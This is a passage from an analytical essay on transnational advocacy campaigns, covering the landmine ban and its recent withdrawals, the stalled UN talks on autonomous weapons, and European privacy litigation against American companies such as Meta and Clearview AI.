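In 1996 the International Committee of the Red Cross published a study of 26 conflicts since 1940, which concluded that mines had rarely decided a battle and had often injured the troops who laid them. That April, fifteen retired American officers, including Norman Schwarzkopf, the commander in the 1991 Gulf War, signed an open letter telling President Clinton that a ban would be militarily responsible. Defence ministries could not dismiss these officers as naive, and their support let politicians treat the military question as open. Krause (2014), in *Transnational civil society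 activism and international security politics*, lists high uncertainty about policy as one of the main conditions for success in this field. The others are the chance to reframe the issue, substantial resources and strategic partnerships.

### Who hosted the talks and how they voted

The campaign's partners were mid-sized governments, such as Canada, Norway, Austria, Belgium and South Africa. They could provide the money, conference halls and legal drafters that the campaign lacked. A host government also chooses whom to invite and proposes the rules of procedure. To take full part in the Oslo talks, governments first had to endorse a declaration in favour of a complete ban, so opponents could not join just to slow the talks down. The ICBL had a seat as an observer.

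Delegates in Oslo could settle disputes by a two-thirds vote, so a single government could no longer stop the talks. A government that disliked a clause had to find allies, which was hard because most of those present had already accepted the aim of a ban.

In her Nobel lecture, reproduced in Santa Clara University's *Jody Williams Reflects on Working Toward Peace*, Williams credited the treaty to small and middle powers working with civil society. Many writers went further and called the ban a triumph for a new global civil society connected by email. Beier's *'Emailed applications are preferred'* questions that reading. He treats advertisements for mine clearance jobs that asked for applications by email as a sign of how people without such technology went unheard. The criticism resembles Pallas's worry about campaigns that international organisations start. However, the ICBL had groups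 in many mined countries, and most African governments supported a ban before Oslo, so the campaign was not simply a Western project.

### The American exceptions

The United States joined the talks in August 1997 and asked for several changes. It wanted to keep mines in South Korea, where they helped to defend the border with the North. It also wanted an exemption for the anti-personnel mines that it packed together with anti-tank mines, and the right to delay compliance by nine years and to withdraw in wartime. The conference gave the Americans an extra day to find support. They didn't find enough, so they dropped the proposals and announced that they would not sign.

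There was a good case for compromise. American membership would have brought in the strongest military power, made the treaty harder for others to ignore and bound later presidents. But other countries with tense borders would have asked for exceptions like the one for Korea. Exempting advanced American mines would also have let a rich army keep better weapons while poorer armies gave up cheap ones. The campaign's slogan was "no exceptions, no reservations, no loopholes", and delegates mostly agreed.

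This success is hard to generalise from. Price's later review found that one study attributed Amnesty's influence to its refusal to compromise, while another attributed the success of Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, to pragmatic work with insiders. In Oslo, refusing the exceptions kept the most important potential member out of the treaty but left a simple rule that makes breaches easy to recognise.

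### What changed after 1997

By 2025 the treaty had 166 members, with 31 countries outside it, according to *Major Findings* (2025) from Landmine Monitor, the ICBL's yearly report. Five departures and one new member have since brought the total to 162. Members have destroyed more than 55 million stored mines, and 94 countries have finished destroying theirs, Global Rift reports, citing the 2026 edition. Thirty-two members have cleared all their known minefields, most recently Croatia. The number of countries with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 by 2024.

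These are strong results, particularly on stockpiles, because a destroyed mine can never hurt anyone. But the count includes some old mines that were due for disposal, and millions more remain in national stockpiles, according to Global Issues' *UN urges adherence to mine ban treaty* (2026).

Landmine Monitor counted about 25 people killed or injured each day in 1999 and about nine a day in 2013. The number then rose as wars spread in Syria, Yemen, Afghanistan and Ukraine, and armed groups made large numbers of improvised mines. In 2025 there were at least 6,929 casualties, or about 19 a day, the highest total since 2020. About 84% of them were civilians, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). The totals include casualties from other unexploded munitions. Recording has improved since 1999, so the early figures are probably too low.

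Myanmar (1,891) and Syria (1,602) had half of the world's casualties in 2025, and neither country has joined the treaty. The recent rise is therefore weak evidence that members are ignoring their promises, but it does show that the ban has not reached some of the worst wars. Mine clearers also released less land as safe in 2025, and donors are concentrating their money on a few countries at war, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026).

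Open use of anti-personnel mines became rare among governments outside the treaty. Russia and Myanmar are the main exceptions, and the 2026 report also found new use by North Korea and Iran. More than fifty countries once made the mines, but by 2024 only about a dozen still did or kept the option to. The legal trade nearly disappeared.

### The United States outside the treaty

The American military last used anti-personnel mines on any scale in Iraq and Kuwait in 1991, and used a single one in Afghanistan in 2002, according to Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines*. For most of the time since 1991, the United States also made and exported none, and it gave more money than any other country to clear mines abroad. Presidents still changed the official policy repeatedly.

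| Year | President | Policy on anti-personnel mines |
|---|---|---|
| 1997–98 | Clinton | Declines to sign, but aims to join by 2006 if the military finds alternatives |
| 2004 | Bush | Drops the aim of joining |
| 2014 | Obama | Ends production and purchases, and limits use to the Korean Peninsula |
| 2020 | Trump | Allows self-deactivating mines anywhere, if a regional commander approves |
| 2022 | Biden | Restores the limit to the Korean Peninsula |
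| 2024 | Biden | Sends mines to Ukraine as an exception |
| 2025 | Trump | Ends the geographic limits and orders a new policy |

The treaty was not the only reason for this restraint. Congress stopped exports five years before anyone signed it. American forces also had air power and precision weapons, and they had little use for minefields because they were mostly advancing or hunting insurgents. But the treaty gave domestic critics a standard for judging each president, and both Obama and Biden moved towards its terms.

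The standard was easy to abandon because no outside body could enforce it. Biden sent mines to Ukraine two years after restricting them. In December 2025 Trump's defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a memo that called landmines and similar weapons important for denying ground to an enemy. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the memo also lets commanders decide where to use them. Campaigners had used a foreign treaty to change American conduct for decades without a Senate vote, which meant that one official could reverse the change.

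### Were mines worth little to the armies that gave them up?

Sceptics think the campaign won because it chose an easy target. In their view, mines were cheap, old and of little military importance by the 1990s, especially to European armies that no longer expected an invasion. The treaty also does not cover mines that only a vehicle sets off, or weapons that a soldier fires by remote control, so armies could use these to replace much of what they gave up.

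The countries that stayed out of the landmine ban include the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and both Koreas, all of which had large armies or hostile borders. Finland, which shares a border of about 1,300 kilometres with Russia, waited until 2012 to join because its defence plans relied on mines. Poland ratified the treaty in the same year.

Still, low military value cannot be the whole explanation. Many countries, including Mozambique, Cambodia and Angola, joined after recent wars in which they had used mines heavily. Armies had kept the weapon for decades, and defence ministries resisted the ban until the campaign made them justify keeping mines. Perhaps the military value was low enough for political pressure to overcome in most countries, but not in those that expected a land war.

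The war in Ukraine has since raised the military value of landmines. Dense Russian fields of anti-tank and anti-personnel mines helped stop Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive. Lloyd Austin, then the US defence secretary, justified the 2024 shipment of US landmines to Ukraine by saying the country needed ways to slow Russian troops (Mutalov, 2024, *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine*).

### The withdrawals and Ukraine's suspension

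Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice of withdrawal on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025). All five cited the danger from Russia. A withdrawal takes effect after six months, but if the country is at war at that point, the treaty binds it until the war ends. Poland's withdrawal was the last to take effect, in February 2026. Abramson says no other humanitarian disarmament treaty has had as many withdrawals, and reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to make mines again.

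Ukraine cannot leave the treaty while it is fighting, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending it. Its foreign ministry argued that Russia's mass use of mines gave Russia an unfair advantage. Landmine Monitor has found that Ukraine uses anti-personnel mines too. The other members rejected the suspension at their meeting that December. The campaign's researchers pointed out at a press conference that the treaty applies in all circumstances and allows no reservations, so a war does not excuse a member from it (UNOG Newsroom, *UNIDIR Press conference*, 2025).

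The campaign accepts that the five withdrawals were legal but considers them a mistake. Mark Hiznay, an editor of Landmine Monitor (2025), argued that if the five countries use mines, clearing the land and helping the victims could take decades and enormous resources. Mines or other explosives may already contaminate almost a quarter of Ukraine's territory. Some delegates at the December meeting denied that mines were useful enough to justify the harm, while others acknowledged the five countries' fears. The members' joint report expressed "regret". New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, thought this was too weak.

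These events are serious evidence against the strongest claim for the ban, that it would hold in war as well as in peace. Six members gave up or set aside their obligations once they faced, or feared, a Russian invasion. The rule against leaving in wartime did not stop them, because the governments that feared a war left before one began, and the one already at war ignored the rule.

It is less clear that the norm is collapsing everywhere. Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed in the treaty. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined while the five were leaving, and the 2026 report does not list any of the five among the countries that used mines. The five also followed the legal procedure and explained their decisions to the other members, which suggests that they still thought the ban carried some weight. A better test will come if one of them is attacked, or if a government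 that feels no such threat decides to leave.

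## The campaign against autonomous weapons

In 2013 several veterans of the landmine campaign applied its method to a form of artificial intelligence, asking governments to ban weapons that choose their own targets. They took the proposal to the UN convention whose members had failed to agree on a landmine ban in 1996. They won over most governments, but the convention still required consensus, the rule that had blocked the landmine ban. By early December 2026 there was no treaty, and no government had opened negotiations anywhere else.

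An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has switched it on. A remote-controlled drone is not autonomous, because the soldier flying it picks the target. Some navies have long had guns that shoot down incoming missiles automatically, since a crew could not react in time. Some drones in Ukraine are close to the boundary, because a pilot chooses the target but software steers the drone over the last stretch if jamming cuts the radio link. Diplomats argued for years about how to define autonomous weapons. In September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining them, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

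### How the cause found its sponsors

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in London in April 2013 with more than twenty organisations in ten countries, according to the robotics site Robohub. It wanted a ban on developing, making and using autonomous weapons before armies came to depend on them. Its first coordinator, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, had worked on the landmine ban, and Jody Williams was among the campaign's founders. Mines Action Canada produced Erin Hunt's *Campaigner's Kit* (2019).

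Academics had raised the alarm earlier. The roboticist Noel Sharkey and three colleagues founded a committee on robot arms control in 2009, but the large human rights and disarmament organisations took little interest at first. The political scientist Charli Carpenter used this delay as a case in her 2014 book *"Lost" Causes*, a study of why some harms become international causes and others do not.

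Carpenter held focus groups with staff of leading organisations. She concluded that a few well-connected "gatekeepers" largely decide which causes a network takes up. Besides the seriousness of the harm, they consider whether another group already owns the subject, whether it fits their own expertise, and whether the people proposing it are credible. Killer robots sounded like science fiction, and there were no victims to interview. Human Rights Watch nevertheless called for a ban in November 2012, and the campaign started five months later.

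In arms control, the gatekeepers are Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross. Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, cite Carpenter's finding that international rule-making followed when these two took up small arms, but not on depleted uranium, which they neglected. This pattern does not prove that the gatekeepers caused the rule-making, because they may prefer causes that are likely to succeed. Other research on disarmament groups gives more weight to individual staff, who move between organisations and promote issues that suit their expertise and careers.

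### What AI researchers added

Surgeons and retired generals vouched for the landmine campaign, while the campaign against autonomous weapons had the backing of people who understood the technology, some of whom could also refuse to build it.

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that also campaigns on frontier AI, published an open letter from AI and robotics researchers. Sauer (2016), in *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, counted more than 3,000 signatories and said the letter warned of a "military AI arms race". Two years later, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies in 26 countries signed another letter, to the UN convention.

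In April 2018, 50 researchers went further and threatened to boycott the South Korean university KAIST over a research centre it ran with Hanwha Systems, an arms company. KAIST soon said it would not work on autonomous weapons. The same month, 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. In June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

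In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) gives two explanations for these successes. Governments listened to the researchers because they were recognised experts who largely agreed with one another, and because the debate was still at an early, technical stage. Companies listened because skilled researchers were scarce and could easily find other jobs. Belfield credits the researchers with helping to put the subject on the UN's agenda, but finds that they had not blocked military research on AI.

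The gains inside companies did not last. Other contractors continued Project Maven, and in February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons. In 2018, two Google employees opposing a censored search engine for China had already called fighting one project at a time "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". A later pledge by Boston Dynamics and other robot makers against arming general-purpose robots was "very narrow in scope", according to *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026).

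A company can still refuse to let its technology be used in autonomous weapons, but the government may penalize it. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk.

### Ten years of expert talks

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons took up autonomous weapons within months of the campaign's launch. Rosert and Sauer report that governments almost unanimously credit the campaign for this. The convention was especially attractive because the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all belonged to it.

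Members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held three informal meetings on autonomous weapons between 2014 and 2016 and then set up a formal group of experts. In 2019 they agreed on eleven principles, including that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for their use. In 2023 they told the group to formulate elements of an "instrument, without prejudging its nature", which allowed governments that wanted a treaty to keep working on the same text as those that wanted voluntary guidelines.

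The Dutch chair of the group wrote a series of drafts. By September 2025, 42 countries considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and more than 70 did a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The United States and Russia weakened the version that the group adopted in September 2026.

### The votes in the General Assembly

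Campaigners and friendly governments also took the issue to the UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote and none has a veto. Austria led the first resolution in 2023. Its supporters asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and the 2024 resolution added two days of consultations in New York. The First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted on the resolutions, and the full Assembly confirmed the first three by similar margins.

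| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | Governments voting against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The most important change was that the United States began voting against the resolutions. The Biden administration had supported the first two while opposing a treaty, so the early totals overstate the support for binding rules. The Trump administration voted against the third and fourth. The 2026 resolution was also more demanding, calling on the convention's members to "advance to negotiations" (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

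Public opinion also seems to favour the campaign. Løvold cites a poll for the Future of Life Institute in which 94 per cent of British respondents supported a treaty. But an advocate paid for that poll, and respondents gave up nothing by agreeing. Assembly resolutions are not binding, so the votes could embarrass the opponents but not overrule them.

### The review conference of November 2026

The convention's members hold a review conference every five years, and campaigners saw the one starting in Geneva on 16 November as their chance to obtain a negotiating mandate. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed holding 25 days of talks and producing a draft protocol, a binding addition to the convention, in 2027. Løvold (2026) notes in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that the proposal did not specify any prohibitions.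 The Peruvian diplomat Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested taking until 2028.

Russia blocked the opening session over the European Union's right to speak. Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official interviewed in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), said the conference never formally adopted its agenda or rules of procedure and worked informally all week.

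A clear majority backed negotiations on a protocol. The American delegation preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that the existing laws of war already covered the weapons. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the majority's concessions on the final night. The "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the draft still included the word "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three neither was in the draft.

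Governments agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028, and to decide afterwards whether it will be binding. Jurist reported that the Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called this a "significant step forward". One diplomat told Reuters that a protocol "remains a possibility", according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate.

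The gain over 2023 is small. The experts are now allowed to write a whole instrument rather than only list its elements, but they still don't know what kind of instrument it is, and any member can still stop them. Before the conference, the campaign had asked governments to reject any mandate that didn't specify an outcome, calling it a waste of resources. The pro-treaty governments accepted one anyway, probably because they would otherwise have left with nothing.

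Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that the campaign found 98 countries at the conference that supported or were open to a binding instrument, but counts 130 in all. It counts about a dozen opponents.

### Why earlier bans were easier

In 2020, Belfield thought the campaign's prospects looked similar to those of the landmine campaign at the same stage. Rosert and Sauer were more doubtful that year because they thought the campaign had copied its predecessors too closely. They compared autonomous weapons with landmines and with blinding lasers, which the convention's members banned in 1995 before any army had deployed them. The laser ban is the only complete ban on a weapon negotiated inside the convention, so it is the precedent campaigners most want to repeat.

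The campaign against autonomous weapons has had no existing victims to point to. Landmine survivors could address delegates, and although lasers had blinded few people, everyone could imagine going blind. An autonomous weapon leaves the same wounds as any other bomb or bullet. Campaigners argue that governments should act before there are casualties, as they did with lasers. Human Rights Watch's *Growing International Movement Against Killer Robots* (2017) called the weapons the "number one future threat to civilians". Campaigners now add that the technology is already on the battlefield. That makes the matter more urgent but does not provide clear evidence of harm by autonomous weapons, because outsiders can rarely tell whether a person or a program chose the target. Press reports often list drone attacks of every kind as examples of autonomous weapons in use.

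The campaign sought to prohibit a function rather than a distinct object. Inspectors can count mines and watch an army destroy them, but a software update could add autonomy to a drone overnight. Rosert and Sauer therefore recommended a positive duty to keep weapons under human control instead of a ban. The campaign was already moving that way, and the treaty outline it published in late 2019 combined a general duty of human control with narrower prohibitions. Its members point out that the landmine treaty relies mainly on governments' own reports to check compliance. But a false report about software would be much harder to expose than a hidden minefield.

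Autonomous weapons have high military value, whereas major armies saw little need for blinding lasers and many could do without mines. Autonomous weapons could react faster, put fewer soldiers at risk and let drones keep working when an enemy jams their signals. Campaigners reply that rivals will gain the same advantages, leaving everyone less safe, and that the weapons will spread to armed groups. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, has also warned that they could soon become widely accessible. These arguments give governments good reason to want a common rule, but not to give up the weapons alone. A country at war will find them least persuasive, as Ukraine's suspension of the landmine treaty suggests.

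The campaign borrowed the argument that had worked against mines, that the weapon cannot tell a soldier from a child. This will always be true of a mine, but software may improve. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Rosert and Sauer warn that the argument implies autonomous weapons become acceptable once they can make the distinction. They would rather campaigners argued that letting a machine decide to kill a person violates human dignity, however accurate the machine is. The campaign did use this argument, and now objects to "digital dehumanisation", the reduction of people to data. But Rosert and Sauer say an effective framing is simple, concrete and emotional, and dignity is more abstract than a photograph of an amputee.

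The campaign has since adopted much of this advice on substance. Türk and the Red Cross also want a ban on systems that target people and limits on the rest, which would leave room for automatic missile defence. Support has grown since 2020, when about 30 countries favoured a ban. Now 130 favour a binding instrument, although that is a weaker commitment. The better design may have won over hesitant governments, but it didn't persuade Washington or Moscow, which suggests that military value and the consensus rule were the real obstacles.

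Rosert and Sauer also wanted campaigners to stay in the convention and press for majority voting instead of consensus, because a treaty without the military powers would achieve less. Members would have to make that change over the objections of the governments that benefit most from the consensus rule. The 2026 conference could not even adopt its agenda against Russia's wishes.

### A treaty outside the convention

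Supporters have two models for leaving the existing talks. A friendly government could invite willing countries to a separate conference, as Canada did for landmines and Norway did for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Or a majority in the UN General Assembly could open negotiations, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed country has joined.

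After the November conference, Løvold concluded that governments serious about a treaty would have to pursue it elsewhere. Belgium, one of the seven sponsors, had warned in October that failure would badly weaken confidence in the convention. Rauf told Deen that the most committed governments are increasingly prepared to leave, but expects any decision to depend on what the 2027 and 2028 talks produce. The two-year mandate therefore gives hesitant governments a reason to wait while armies keep buying the weapons.

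A separate treaty could be stricter and quicker, and it might influence outsiders, as the landmine ban did for a time. It would give companies and researchers a legal standard to cite when they turn down military work. Membership is the difficulty, since none of the seven governments that proposed the protocol is a leading developer of autonomous weapons. Unlike the landmine ban, it would also do little for a member whose hostile neighbour kept the weapons. Governments near Russia would probably be the hardest to recruit, since five of them have left the landmine treaty.

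## Privacy: European law against American companies

Unlike campaigners against autonomous weapons, who are still asking governments to write a rule, privacy campaigners already had one. The European Union has restricted exports of personal data since 1995, and people whose data a company sends abroad can complain to a national regulator. The United States has no general privacy law, only separate statutes for subjects such as medical records and children's data. Broader bills in 2022 and 2024 never reached a vote in the full House. The 2022 bill stalled partly because California Democrats objected that it would override their state's stronger law, an objection since raised again in the fight over frontier AI.

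American privacy groups therefore had good reason to help with European cases. EPIC, for example, advised the judges in the most important one as a friend of the court. The main litigant was an Austrian, Max Schrems, who complained that American surveillance violated his rights in Europe. These cases fit the boomerang pattern only loosely, because Europeans were defending their own data and Americans stood to gain only if the pressure changed American law or the companies' products.

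### How Europe can stop a transfer

A company may send personal data out of the EU only if the data will be adequately protected at its destination. The European Commission can decide that a country meets this test, and companies may then send data there freely. Otherwise, a company can use standard contractual clauses, a model contract in which the foreign recipient promises to meet European standards. The law also makes exceptions for necessary transfers such as hotel bookings, according to *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* by noyb, the Vienna campaign group that Schrems founded in 2017.

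A large company can treat a fine as a cost of business. An order to stop data transfers is more serious, because Facebook could hardly have run a single worldwide network while keeping its European users' data in Europe. The legal scholar Schwartz (2013) thought this power to block transfers had increased the EU's influence on international decisions about privacy.

European regulators first used the threat of blocking data transfers against their own neighbours. France, Germany and several other countries passed data protection laws in the 1970s and set up authorities to enforce them. Italy, Belgium, Spain and Greece still had no such law at the end of the 1980s, and the Commission had put off proposing a common European one. In 1989 the French authority refused to let Fiat send staff records from France to Turin until the Italian company signed a contract promising to protect them to French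 standards. Many more orders like this would have obstructed the single European market, which the Commission wanted to complete by 1992. It proposed a data protection directive in 1990, and the EU adopted it in 1995 after years of business lobbying against it.

In *Building Transnational Civil Liberties*, Newman (2008) tested the usual explanations of European integration against this history. He found that neither bargains between governments nor the combined influence of business and EU institutions explained it well. He instead credits the national privacy authorities, which had expertise, legal powers granted by their own parliaments, and close contacts with one another. The directive's strongest tool thus came from officials who had been enforcing privacy law for more than a decade, and campaigners learned to use it later.

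### Schrems's complaint and the 2015 judgment

In 2000 the Commission decided that American protection was adequate for companies that joined a voluntary scheme called Safe Harbour. More than 4,000 eventually joined, including Facebook. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that the agency was collecting data from large American internet companies.

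Facebook ran its European business from Dublin, so Schrems, then a law student, complained that month to the Irish data protection commissioner. He asked the commissioner to stop Facebook from sending his data to the United States. The commissioner refused to investigate because the European Commission had already found Safe Harbour adequate. Schrems went to the Irish High Court, which asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the Commission's decision barred national regulators from investigating.

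The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-362/14* (October 2015) held that the Commission's Safe Harbour decision did not stop national regulators from independently examining complaints about data transfers to America. Only the Court could strike the decision down, and it did so. A country's protection has to be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, and the Commission had never established that America's was. Safe Harbour bound the companies but not the American government, and the companies had to ignore its rules whenever these conflicted with national security. Europeans also had no legal means to see, correct or erase the data that American agencies held about them.

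Snowden's disclosures also affected the legislature while the EU was negotiating the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in 2018 and raised the maximum fine to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. Business lobbyists had influenced many members of the European Parliament until the disclosures drew public attention to privacy. Newman (2016) argues in *Transnational Policy-Making, Issue Salience, and the Development of Privacy Regulation* that when an issue becomes prominent, European leaders try to protect their legitimacy, which gives civil society groups more room to influence the law.

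### The 2020 judgment

Facebook continued to send data to the United States, now relying on standard contractual clauses, and Schrems reworded his complaint to cover them. The Irish regulator asked the courts whether the clauses were valid instead of deciding the complaint, and the question reached the Court of Justice in 2018. In 2016 the Commission had approved the Privacy Shield, the successor to Safe Harbour. Its main new feature was an Ombudsperson, whom Lawrope describes as an official independent of the intelligence community who would handle complaints about surveillance.

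In July 2020 the Court struck down the Privacy Shield too. It found that American surveillance programmes went beyond what was strictly necessary and that the Ombudsperson did not give Europeans adequate judicial protection (DataGuidance, 2020). *EU-US Data Transfers* (Wahl, 2020) explains that the clauses survived because they contain mechanisms for reaching the required level of protection. But companies now had to check whether the destination country's law let the recipient comply with them, and regulators had to stop the transfer if it did not.

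Ireland's regulator took nearly three more years to apply this to Facebook. In May 2023 it fined Meta, Facebook's parent company, €1.2 billion and gave it five months to suspend the transfers. The other national regulators had insisted on the fine over Irish objections. Meta had told investors that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from Europe if it could no longer transfer data. It did not have to, because the Commission approved a third agreement in July, before the deadline. Ten years after his complaint, Schrems had won both judgments but had not stopped the transfers.

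### The 2023 agreement and its challengers

The third agreement, the Data Privacy Framework, relies on an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2022. The order limits American surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate, and creates a Data Protection Review Court to hear complaints from Europeans. Complainants never learn whether American agencies had been watching them. According to noyb, the administration created the court by executive order because it could not get a law passed, and the court is really part of the Justice Department. A president can change or revoke the order at any time.

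Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the agreement soon after it took effect. The judges dismissed his case in September 2025. They held that bulk collection of data does not need prior authorisation if a court can review it afterwards, and that the new review court could provide that review, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *EU General Court Upholds EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*. They judged the agreement on the facts of 2023, so they did not consider President Trump's dismissal in January 2025 of the Democratic members of a privacy board that helps oversee the surveillance agencies.

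Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice that October. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) lists four grounds. He argues that the review court is too dependent on the government because of the rules for appointing and dismissing its judges, and that it is not a court established by law because an executive order created it. He also objects to bulk collection without prior authorisation and to the president's power to add to its permitted purposes in secret. Ireland and the United States are parties to the case, and the judges have let Microsoft take part on the Commission's side, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews (2026).

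A new problem arose in June 2026, when the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. EU treaty law requires independent oversight of data protection, and the FTC enforces the companies' promises under the agreement. The European Commission's decision mentions the FTC 259 times, by noyb's count. In July, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, asked the European Commission to review the agreement.

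Officials on both sides say nothing important has changed. The Commission's Louisa Klingvall told a conference in November that the ruling mainly affects the commercial part of the agreement rather than government access to data. Duball (2026), in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, also quotes an American official who thinks the FTC can enforce the promises as before. That reasonably describes the FTC's daily work, but the legal question is whether the FTC is independent. Latombe's appeal was still pending in late November. Rath (2026) reported in *Datentransfers in die USA* that Schrems had announced a new suit in July but had not yet filed it. More than 3,700 organisations were using the agreement.

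### What changed in American law

European pressure did win some protections. Congress passed the Judicial Redress Act in 2016, which lets citizens of approved countries sue over certain misuses of records held by American agencies. Biden's executive order went further and restricted the surveillance itself. *The Transformation of Privacy and Surveillance Rules in the Transatlantic Space*, a conference paper, attributes such changes to alliances between groups in the two jurisdictions and to the order in which each side made its decisions. The Schrems litigation fits this account. An American leaked the evidence, an Austrian sued in Ireland, and American civil liberties lawyers explained their country's surveillance law to the judges.

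The law that authorises the surveillance has changed much less. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the NSA collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, including their messages to and from Americans. Congress renewed it in 2018 and again in 2024, when it widened the range of companies that have to cooperate. Section 702 expired in June 2026. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) attributes the collapse of Democratic support to Trump's choice of a loyalist to run the intelligence office, so the expiry can't be credited to European pressure. Existing court orders allow collection to continue until 17 March 2027.

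The reformers in Congress mostly want a warrant requirement to protect Americans, which would do little for Europeans. A threat to trade persuaded officials under three presidents to negotiate, but none of the agreements required Congress to rewrite Section 702. Nash (2025) concluded in *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe* that the current agreement was vulnerable to political shifts in Washington. American landmine policy was also vulnerable to such shifts.

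### Clearview AI ignores the fines

Clearview AI, a small New York company, copied billions of photographs of faces from websites and sold a search tool to the police. An officer can upload a picture of a stranger and get links to other pictures of the same person. In May 2021 four organisations complained to national regulators. Privacy International filed in Britain and France, the Hermes Center in Italy, Homo Digitalis in Greece and noyb in Austria. This was close to the multiple boomerang of the Latin American human rights groups, except that the campaigners pressed regulators instead of governments.

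All five regulators found against the company. The Dutch authority reached the same conclusion later, after its own investigation.

| Country | Decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | €20 million fine and deletion order, 2022 | No reported payment |
| Britain | £7.5 million fine and deletion order, 2022 | A tribunal overturned the decision in 2023, and a higher one sent the case back in 2025 |
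| Greece | €20 million fine and deletion order, 2022 | No reported payment |
| France | €20 million fine and deletion order, 2022 | Another €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not complied |
| Austria | Ruled the processing illegal and ordered deletion of the complainant's data, 2023 | No fine |
| Netherlands | €30.5 million fine, 2024, with further penalties for continued violations | Clearview rejected the decision as unlawful |

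The fines total about €100 million, and no regulator has reported receiving any of it. Clearview maintains that European law does not apply to it because it has no offices or customers in the EU. The GDPR covers foreign companies that monitor the behaviour of people in Europe, so the regulators have the better legal argument, but they have no practical way to enforce their decisions. Clearview has no European bank account or subsidiary that they could pursue, and American courts generally refuse to collect another government's fines.

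The regulators had more success with Clearview's potential customers. Sweden's authority fined the Swedish police in 2021 for using the tool, which made it a risky purchase for any other European force. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. A conviction could make it hard for the managers to travel to Europe.

An American state law achieved more than all these foreign decisions. Since 2008, Illinois has required companies to get consent before collecting biometric data such as face scans, and it lets individuals sue. The American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview there in 2020, and in a 2022 settlement Clearview agreed to stop selling access to its face database to most private companies nationwide. In 2025, a judge approved another settlement that gave the people in the photographs a 23% stake in the company, because it could not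 afford to pay them in cash.

### Why Meta could not do the same

Meta has offices, staff and advertisers in Europe, so it cannot easily ignore a European regulator. The day the GDPR took effect in May 2018, noyb filed complaints arguing that Facebook and Instagram were forcing users to accept personalised advertising. The Irish regulator fined Meta €390 million over this in January 2023. Later that year, after further rulings, Meta began asking Europeans to either consent to personalised advertising or pay for a version without adverts. This was a change to Meta's business, though noyb considered it a false choice and complained again.

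Meta made the changes in Europe but did not give Americans the same choice. It could do this because an advertising setting is easier to vary by country than a charging port. In April 2018 it had also arranged to move about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from its Irish company to its American one, which put them outside the GDPR. In May 2018 Microsoft, by contrast, offered the GDPR's main rights to its customers worldwide. The Brussels effect therefore depended partly on how much each company earned from the data.

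European enforcement is also slow. Companies usually appeal, and Ireland cannot collect a fine until a court confirms it, so the country has received only a small fraction of the billions it has imposed. Of the 890 cases noyb listed in October 2026, 408 were still pending.

### The countries and states that copied Europe

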